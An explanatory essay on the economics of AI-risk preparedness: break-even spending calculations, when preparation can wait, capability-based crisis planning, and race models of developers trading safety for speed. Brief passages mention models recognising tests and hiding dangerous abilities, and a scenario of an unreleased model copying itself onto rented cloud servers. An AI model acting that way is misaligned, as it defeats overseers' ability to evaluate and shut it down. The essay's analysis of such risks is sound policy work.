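A break-even calculation can show whether more spending is justified without finding the best amount. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending another $1 billion is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $1 billion lowers it by only about one in nine million, which is too little to justify the spending.

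Jones's baseline assumes that the first billion dollars would be hardly more productive than any other billion in the first trillion. This is quite pessimistic about early spending, because researchers usually tackle the most promising problems first. If returns diminish steeply, a few extra billion dollars would seem well worth spending, even though 8% of GDP would seem far too much.

Research on computer security suggests how diminishing returns limit the amount worth spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a result by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb that, under broad assumptions, the best spending on security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. For an expected loss of $100,000 per person, the ceiling would be $37,000 per person, or a little over 4% of GDP a year for ten years, though the best amount is often far lower.

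Another approach is to compare the costs and benefits of particular measures. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley listed ways for the US government to reduce the risk of nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and estimated that ten years of them would cost less than $400 billion. They judged that the package would cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even valuing each life at a low $7 million and discounting heavily, they put the benefit at $646 billion.

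This calculation is more concrete than Jones's model, although its figure of 0.1 percentage points is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley argue for the figure by imagining 1,000 worlds that fit everything we know about ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Their best guess is five times higher.

The largest costs in the package are for defence against pandemics. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion over the decade, or $1 billion a year, which is less than the main charitable funders expect to give in 2026. Someone who accepts the calculation could conclude that the big shortfall is in vaccines, protective equipment and disease detection rather than AI safety research. But the $10 billion is a rough cost for one government's programme, and Shulman and Thornley don't claim that spending more would be wasteful.

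Other models give dramatic results because they make stronger assumptions or address a different question. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) considered a 1% chance of extinction when AI takes control and a further 1% chance fifty years later. They found that a planner acting for humanity would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid both. They conclude that the world spends too little on AI safety. But their calculation measures the value of complete safety, which may be impossible to achieve at any level of spending.

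*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the effect of more safety research at a frontier developer during 18 months of very rapid progress. The developer moves computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, and customers lose about two months' worth of service. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. On these assumptions, the reduction in risk far outweighs the lost service, but Gan presents the results as a scenario based on judgements about risk, not as estimates of it.

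Research spending may also be a poor measure of what a country sacrifices for AI safety. The economist Joshua Gans responded to Jones in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development drastically, which Gans thinks won't happen because AI is too valuable. If slowing development is the only way, most of the cost of safety would be lost growth, much as most of the cost of fighting Covid was lost economic activity. A country could then sacrifice hundreds of billions of dollars while barely changing its research grants, so comparing Jones's percentages with grant totals would be misleading.

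The grant totals have also changed quickly. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post, compared Jones's results with global spending of just over $100 million in 2024 and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The recommended spending is about 160 to 800 times the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026. Even if sums like these are the right long-run target, the field has too few experienced people to spend them well at once.

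### Cheaper ways to save a life

A commenter on the same post objected that the money would save far more people, and with much more certainty, if it went to the best global health charities. The commenter put these charities' cost of saving a life at about $5,000, around 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation.

However, the $10 million is the value a government places on a life, while the $5,000 is the cost of saving one, which should be compared with the cost of saving a life through AI safety. If another $1 billion lowered the chance of losing all eight billion people by one in 40,000, it would save 200,000 lives in expectation, at $5,000 each. That is a much larger reduction in risk than the one in 3.4 million needed to justify the spending by the value of American lives alone. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $80,000 per life saved worldwide by their cautious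 estimate of its effect, and about $16,000 by their best guess. Both are excellent value by the standards of US road safety, but worse value than the best health charities.

Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure when they regulate for Americans' safety. This seems right, since a transport department doesn't cancel a safer junction because the money would save more lives in Malawi, and it would be odd to apply that standard only to AI. The objection is stronger for a donor who can give anywhere and cares equally about everyone alive today. To justify funding safety research, such a donor needs either a high estimate of what it achieves or some concern for future generations, whom the baseline model leaves out. Health charities would also eventually run out of opportunities to save a life for $5,000, though one donor probably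 wouldn't exhaust them.

### Harms that the calculation leaves out

Jones's model covers only the possibility that AI kills everyone. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, pointed out that a catastrophe could instead mean mass unemployment, power concentrated in very few hands, or the loss of the fulfilment that people find in work. Economists can't use the value of a statistical life to put a price on any of these, or on most of the other challenges that MacAskill and Moorhouse listed, such as the treatment of digital minds.

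Including such harms would raise the benefits of preparing, but it wouldn't justify adding a fixed percentage to Jones's total. Legal work on digital minds might cost only a few million dollars a year, while support for displaced workers could cost more than all safety research. Each kind of preparation needs its own estimate of what the money would achieve.

Some of this preparation is worthwhile even for people who think the risk of extinction is negligible. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost.

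## Arguments over whether preparation can wait

Even when a measure is worth its cost, it can be better to pay for it later. The calculations in favour of more spending mostly estimate how much to spend before the danger arrives and give little guidance on when to start. A government or donor that spends little today may be neglecting the problem or waiting for better tools, better evidence or a clearer view of what AI will do.

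### Leaving the work to better AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe and answer the boldest version of this argument. If superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, had its own goals and took over, no other preparation would matter. If it instead did what people intended, they could ask it to solve their remaining problems. On this view, AI safety research is the only preparation worth doing now, and the other grand challenges can wait.

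They accept part of this. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today helps only patients who need those drugs before the speedup. After that, AI's discoveries will far outnumber the chemist's.

Falling prices strengthen the argument for waiting. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. A funder with $1 million to spend on AI research assistance could buy four times as much by waiting a year. If each extra piece of work is as useful as the last, waiting is better unless a year's delay destroys more than three-quarters of the work's value.

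That saving applies only to work that AI can do, not to work that takes human time, such as persuading two governments to sign a treaty. People who plan to rely on AI also need to prepare, for example by collecting the data that specialised tools will need. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public. Changing the rules on buying software and protecting data could take a while, so an official who begins only when the crisis starts may get the AI's advice too late.

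### Rules aimed at the wrong harms

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time they can see the harms, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

People who want to wait usually stress the first half of the dilemma, and they have some good examples. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors that would let it read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recount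 this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

Emergency planners can also prepare for the wrong form of a threat. Influenza topped Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for transmission by people without symptoms, who spread much of Covid-19. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use this case to argue that even the most likely scenario seldom happens in the way planners expect.

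Early action can also make a good forecast look bad. In 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Only France and China developed them in those years, and only four more countries have done so since. *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, attributes this to decades of deliberate effort by the United States and its allies. If that is right, anyone who judged Kennedy's warning by whether the weapons spread as predicted would wrongly call it a false alarm.

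The second half of Collingridge's dilemma is an argument against waiting. His remedy was to prefer decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be mistaken. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest that limits on claiming resources in space could be temporary, or could take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case against expecting a sudden transformation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI will matter enormously, as electricity did, but that its effects will take decades to spread through the economy. They therefore want policymakers to focus on reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They also believe drastic measures to control superintelligence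 would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) divided the spread of AI into four stages. Developers improve their models, companies turn the models into products, people begin to use them, and organisations rearrange themselves around what the products can do. The last stage takes decades. When electricity came to factories, owners tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. They needed 40 years to learn that they could send power wherever they wanted it, and to reorganise buildings, training and employment to match.

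Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that design much better successors. He doubted that even this would transform society suddenly, because many of the slowest steps happen outside the laboratory. For example, testing a new medical treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10–15 years. He also argued that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at creative work, where he thought it was far behind the best human scientists.

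The point about creativity looks weaker than it did in July. Genewein and colleagues list several recent mathematical results by AI, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The result fits part of Narayanan's pattern, since proofs can be checked, and it does not shorten clinical trials, but solving a famous open problem surely takes some creativity.

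Some of the leading sceptics of rapid transformation agree that society is preparing too little. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit that will study what slows AI's effects on society, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect those effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. But they think that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change", and they call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences.

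Slow adoption is also a poor reason to delay defences against misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their 2026 essay. A company has to redesign jobs before AI can replace many workers, but a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor want security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. These measures would help against hackers and pathogens whether or not AI was involved.

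They want governments to hold back from "extraordinary" interventions, by which they mean measures that restrict activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden companies not directly responsible for it, or bypass normal law-making. Their main practical objection is that blocking the release of dangerous models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download follow closely behind the best ones. To gain more time, governments would need ever wider powers over research and publishing.

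Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent, computer security, is mixed. Automated tools have been better than unaided humans at finding software flaws for years, and defenders have used them well without governments restricting them. But in the internet's early years, teenagers brought down major shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier government action on security might have reduced the damage.

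Much of this dispute is about speed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that each prediction behind a rapid transformation combines a view of AI's direction with a view of how fast and how far it will go. Someone who accepts the direction and doubts the speed has a reason to postpone some preparation but not to ignore it.

### Chances that expire

Even if superintelligence is safe and helpful, some problems will arise before it exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. That group would then control the more powerful systems that followed, so nobody else could use them to restore the balance of power.

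Other problems come late but are easier to influence early. The norms that governments are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many countries build drone armies. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years, so the people in charge at the start of an intelligence explosion would probably still be in charge at the end.

Institutions can be slow even in an emergency. In 2020, US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have been one reason for the delay.

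The same pandemic also provides the best example of a fast late response. Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme, helped produce a vaccine in nine months, which Fist and colleagues put at more than ten times the normal speed. But scientists had been working on the mRNA technology for decades. Fist and colleagues also stress that the order of inventions matters. AI that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them or criminals exploit them, and a few months' lead for either side could make a large difference.

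An agreement to share power is the clearest example of an opportunity that can expire, because a country that has already reached superintelligence first has little reason to make one. Before then, the United States and China could each promise that, if it got there first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both might sign, because each would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of having everything.

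A simple example shows how the room for a deal shrinks. Suppose each country values its share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so the first trillion dollars matters more than the last. Having everything is then worth 1, and having a quarter is worth 0.5. A 50% chance of winning everything and otherwise getting nothing is also worth 0.5, so a country facing those odds would accept any guaranteed share above 25%.

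| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Smallest share the rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The table assumes that both countries agree on the odds. If each believed it had a 75% chance of winning, each would demand at least 56%, and they could not make a deal. Even if they signed one, the winner might be strong enough to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible is very hard. They hope AI will help countries verify each other's conduct, but the best tools for this may arrive only when the leader no longer wants a deal.

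The same reasoning applies within a country. Today almost every American might support rules to stop one person or a tiny group from taking complete control of the government. Support will be harder to find once some people can see they are likely to be in that group.

### Acting without conclusive evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and difficult to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), attributed the dilemma to the pace and unpredictability of AI progress, while the 2026 edition puts more emphasis on how slowly the evidence arrives. Kapoor and Bommasani helped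 write it and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so the idea isn't held only by people who expect an intelligence explosion.

The evidence may also become harder to collect. According to the 2026 edition, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. In 2025, several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They added safeguards without proof of danger, which still let them release the models.

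*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares the consequences of preparing too early and too late. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. If such AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for model testing, technical staff and monitoring, which would have been useful anyway.

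This is a good argument for cheap, generally useful preparation, but not for every precaution. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a vague appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Badly designed rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage researchers from pursuing inventions, a loss that nobody can measure.

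Very short timelines also weaken the case for some preparation. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposals might not mature in time if human-level AI arrived by 2029. A benefits system that takes five years to build won't help workers who need it in two, and building it isn't urgent if they won't need it for 30. Starting slow projects now makes the most difference if rapid change is perhaps five to fifteen years away.

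Governments could also choose to wait and agree in advance on a trigger for action. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest acting once AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. That is a different measure, but it suggests there may not be long to agree on a trigger. Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic triggers would work. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to challenge them for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy.

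A trigger for action would at least help to distinguish waiting from neglect, because a government that has chosen to wait should be able to say what it is waiting for and who will then act. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment does not cover emerging risks more than two years away, according to Mengesha and colleagues. If officials leave out a risk for this reason, they probably have not made a decision to wait. A separate British exercise assesses 23 national response capabilities and could fill part of the gap.

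### Planning without a forecast

*Radical Optionality*, a paper on governing AI under uncertainty, assumes that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee transformative AI and so cannot wait until it exists. They would then have to decide what to build without knowing which crisis will come. Capability-based planning, which armed forces and emergency agencies already use, deals with this by starting from what a government must be able to do in many different crises.

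Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials don't need to know how likely this is to work out who would detect it, which agency would take charge and whether anyone could legally order a shutdown. Mengesha and colleagues turn this kind of exercise into a procedure:

1. Planners choose scenarios for variety instead of likelihood. The pilot covered biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and concentration of power. Within each class, the researchers varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations.
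2. They list capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target. "Contain deployment", for example, means limiting the harm from a model that is already in use.
3. They judge whether each capability applies in each scenario, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
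4. They choose a decision rule. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects.

The pilot rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, so its results are mainly illustrative. The researchers thought the government could rarely use a capability in time without preparing it first. Getting institutions to mobilise and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except one that counted only decisive measures. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed models.

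If the pattern holds in a larger study, governments could start work on the highest-ranked capabilities before they agree on how likely each disaster is. But the method still relies on some judgements about the future. It gives unlikely scenarios as much influence as likely ones, and the researchers say their scenarios fit a rapid take-off better than slow progress. The method also compares AI preparations only with each other, so it cannot show that the best of them deserves money that would otherwise go to hospitals.

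### Which tasks can wait

The table sorts some of the main tasks, based largely on the arguments of MacAskill and Moorhouse, Sarma and colleagues, and Narayanan and Kapoor.

| Task | When to do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand, beyond present needs | Later | AI may soon do far more of it |
| Rules for nanotechnology and for tools that reshape people's preferences | Mostly later, with a few experts now | These technologies will probably come late |
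| Help for workers who lose their jobs | Build the system now, pay when losses appear | Laws and administration take years |
| Defences for hospitals, power grids and DNA suppliers | Now | Attackers can adopt AI quickly |
| Government staff who can test advanced models | Now | Useful on any timeline and slow to recruit |
| Norms for space and autonomous weapons | Now | Early precedents may last |
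| Agreements to limit or share power | Now | They get harder once a winner emerges |
| Broad restrictions on releasing models | Disputed | They may gain only a few months |

The view that preparation can wait could explain why few people work on rules for nanotechnology. It explains hospitals' weak cyber defences much less well, because even Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in improving them now.

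The two sides still disagree strongly about less familiar problems. Someone who expects decades of gradual adaptation has little reason to draft laws on digital minds this year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse think research on such laws should begin before an intelligence explosion. They also favour measures to slow the explosion, including mandatory testing before release, though they think such rules would probably need international agreement.

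Both sides consider how much it would help to gain a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor think that is little to gain from sweeping controls over AI companies, though they accept that milder measures, such as voluntary testing before release, could give defenders useful time to prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting AI's help a few months earlier could be enormously useful during an intelligence explosion, when a few months might bring as much progress as years normally do.

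## Economic models of developers' incentives

A developer can take the risks of AI seriously and still spend nearly all its money on capability. It can charge millions of customers for a better model, but if it funds pathogen detection or publishes a way to control advanced AI, it cannot charge everyone who becomes a little safer as a result. Economists use the term appropriability for how much of a benefit its producer can collect, and most kinds of preparation have very low appropriability.

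### A bargain that no company would buy

In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. It should add up what each person would pay for one more unit, and keep buying until the sum falls to what that unit costs:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Each MB is one person's marginal benefit, and MC is the marginal cost. For a loaf of bread, only the eater's benefit counts, so shops can leave the decision to each customer. For a public good, everyone's benefit counts toward the sum, but a private buyer considers only its own benefit.

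Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and cuts society's expected loss from AI by $20 billion. Society should buy it, but a developer that would bear 2% of the loss would gain only $400 million from the measure and end up $600 million worse off. It would have to bear at least 5% of the loss to break even. If it could instead spend the $1 billion on a model that brings in $1.5 billion, its shareholders would prefer the model. Jones's calculations count the lives of a whole population, so they are a poor guide to what a company would choose.

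Five companies like this one would together gain $2 billion from the measure. If they split the cost, each would come out $200 million ahead. But three could cover the whole cost and still gain slightly, so each company can hope to be one of the two that pay nothing. According to Economic Sociology's *Paul Samuelson* (2017), Samuelson saw this problem too, pointing out that people gain by pretending to want a public good less than they do.

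*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies' revenue is probably only a small share of the value they create. On its own, this low appropriability would suggest that companies spend too little on capability as well as on preparation. But competition pushes spending on capability up, because part of what a company gains from a better model is business taken from rivals, which is worth a lot to the company but nothing to society.

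### Harm beyond a company's assets

Courts could correct some of this by making developers pay for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed why this fails when the harm is larger than the injurer's assets. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability just like one that creates $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on running it safely.

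This limit could explain the 2% in the example. If a developer with $200 billion in assets could cause a $10 trillion disaster, lowering the chance of that disaster by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $20 billion to society but only $400 million to the developer, even if the courts worked perfectly. The same developer could pay in full for a $50 billion accident, so liability would give it good reason to prevent one. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, but the owners would still lose everything, so their stake would be about the same.

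Legal rules can make a difference even when the company cannot pay in full. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose the $10 trillion disaster has a 1% chance of happening without the $1 billion measure:

- Under strict liability, the measure saves the developer $400 million in expected damages, so it isn't worth buying.
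- Under a negligence rule that requires the measure, a developer that skips it faces expected damages of 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion. Buying the measure removes that liability for $1 billion, so the developer buys it.

For this reason, Shavell concluded that negligence rules reduce the problem, but they work only if courts can tell what proper care is, which is hard for a technology with few past accidents to learn from. Economists also disagree about which rule is better. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* gives conditions under which strict liability leads to more care than negligence, because care costs money and not just effort.

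Insurance could help, but companies have little reason to buy enough of it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 accident, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses the victims would otherwise bear. Shavell (2005) therefore examined laws that require people to hold a minimum level of assets or insurance before doing something dangerous. Compulsory insurance encourages care only if insurers can check how careful their customers are. An insurer could check whether a developer had run a set of tests on a model, but not how hard its staff had looked for problems. Insurers also seem unlikely to cover a $10 trillion loss.

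### Racing to the precipice

Even a developer without rivals would have these reasons to spend too little on preparation. Competition adds another, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, captured in a short mathematical model:

- Several teams (n of them) compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
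- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

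A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains εse/µ. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n. The gain and the cost are equal when

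s = µ / (e × n),

and at that point no team wants to change its safety level. If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would be better off with complete safety, because each would then have a 50% chance of building a working AI instead of 25%. But a team whose rival was completely safe would do best by cutting its own safety to about 0.82. It would then win two-thirds of the time, and its chance of building a working AI would rise to 54%. The rival would then have a reason to cut its own safety, and each team would keep responding to the other's cuts until both reached one-half.

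The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster in other cases:

| Change from the example | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill twice as important (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

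More teams and more enmity between them usually increase the danger. But adding teams can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then neglect safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With the importance of skill set at µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

In a model of AI development by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities take more risks, because they can see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose, and a leader that sees a close rival behind it drops precautions to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them.

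The zeros in the table depend on the model's simplifying assumption that a team can remove all danger by going a little slower.

### When rivals might slow down

Later models differ on whether companies that fear a disaster would hold back. The most pessimistic, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), concludes that companies race however bad the disaster would be. A disaster would hurt a company just as much if a rival's AI caused it, so the harm is the same whether the company wins or loses the race, and only the prize affects its decision. This is right if somebody will build the AI anyway and the risk is the same whoever does, but not if one company's restraint would persuade the others to slow down.

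*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose race could end in disaster. When the risk is high enough compared with the profits, each company wants to stop if, and only if, the other stops. (In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined.) If each company sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point. Both may continue until disaster strikes if they detect a stop too slowly, or if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Quicker detection can even do harm when the companies trust each other moderately, because each then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

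Their second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let companies speed up, pause and start again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the leading company gets ahead of it. What happens depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, α is how fast a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. If g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs for the hazard are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the companies race. Above 1, keeping pace with safety progress is a stable outcome, but racing at all times is not. Between the cutoffs, both are stable, and a company can't end the race just by slowing down. In one numerical example, a leader that slowed down temporarily while its rival kept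 racing would earn about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing too.

The companies in this model care only about lost profits. A danger large enough to threaten those profits may restrain them, but a smaller one may not, even if it would be terrible for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the companies also counted society's losses.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level once, so learning about a rival can only help them decide how much safety to give up. If companies can instead keep adjusting their speed, seeing a rival slow down gives them a reason to slow down too. Secret internal models make such a mutual slowdown harder, because a company can build up a lead before anyone responds.

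Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

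In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much each incentive contributes. In the model, three companies race through the period in which AI goes from automating coding to surpassing the best human scientists. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research, chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

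Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce the hazard before a company accepts it. The answer is 0.25% if the three companies decide together and 8.3% if they race. The 8.3% has three parts:

- 0.25% is impatience, because later profits are worth less.
- 0.5% arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard it adds.
- 7.5% is the fear of losing the commercial prize to a rival.

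In this model, competition matters far more than the simple externality. But the 7.5% comes from Gan setting the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose the speed assumed at the start, not from a measurement. Competition also explains less of the extra risk when the danger is smaller. Its share, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two forces, falls from 65% to 44% if the chance of catastrophe in a race drops to 25%.

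If one company alone adopts the common limit, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for everyone would bring. Gan also finds that companies partly cancel out better safety research by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if companies kept to their old speed, but only to 66% once they sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress instead makes restraint easier. A donor who pays for safety research could therefore slow the race or speed it up slightly, but even in Gan's model the research does much more good than harm.

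### Where the models stop

Real people do seem to take more risks when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which participants played rival developers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, describes the rules. In each round, a player chooses either safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the leader at the end wins a prize. Each unsafe choice adds to the player's own risk of losing everything.

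In a short game, players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, and players also reacted to their opponent's last move. The losses fell only on the player who took the risk, so competition pushed people towards unsafe development even without an externality. A short game is weak evidence about how a company's board would behave.

The models show that sensible, self-interested companies could end up in a dangerous race, but they can't establish that today's companies are in one or how much it has reduced safety spending. Nobody has measured enmity or the value of arriving first, and a result can reverse depending on whether companies can see each other's progress. In Gan's model, a common limit would cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power, practically a halt, but the model leaves out the money companies earn from customers along the way.

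The models also leave out most of what preparedness involves. In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety means the developer's own precautions. Gan's main calculation fixes safety's share of computing power at 5%. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold can include how well prepared institutions are, but it rises at a fixed rate and nobody in the model spends anything to raise it. A race between developers can help to explain why they neglect their own precautions, but not why hospitals, regulators and charities don't do more to prepare.

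### If AI speeds up its own development

Developers' incentives could become more lopsided if AI takes over more of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues worked out the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They roughly estimate that the threshold for this sustained acceleration is a 15% increase in AI research productivity for each extra point on the index.

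Since early 2025, each point of improvement in AI models seems to have raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that their productivity had quadrupled while models improved by about 16 points, and sixteen successive gains of 9% produce roughly a fourfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, but also that the effect of each point is growing.

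Above the threshold, money spent on chips and data would probably earn high returns and attract more investment, but many of the harms would fall on people other than the investors. Workers would have less time to find new jobs, and some economists think a similar problem made Chinese competition so painful for some American workers. A small technical lead could turn into a large gap in power between companies or countries, and everyone would have less time to build safeguards.

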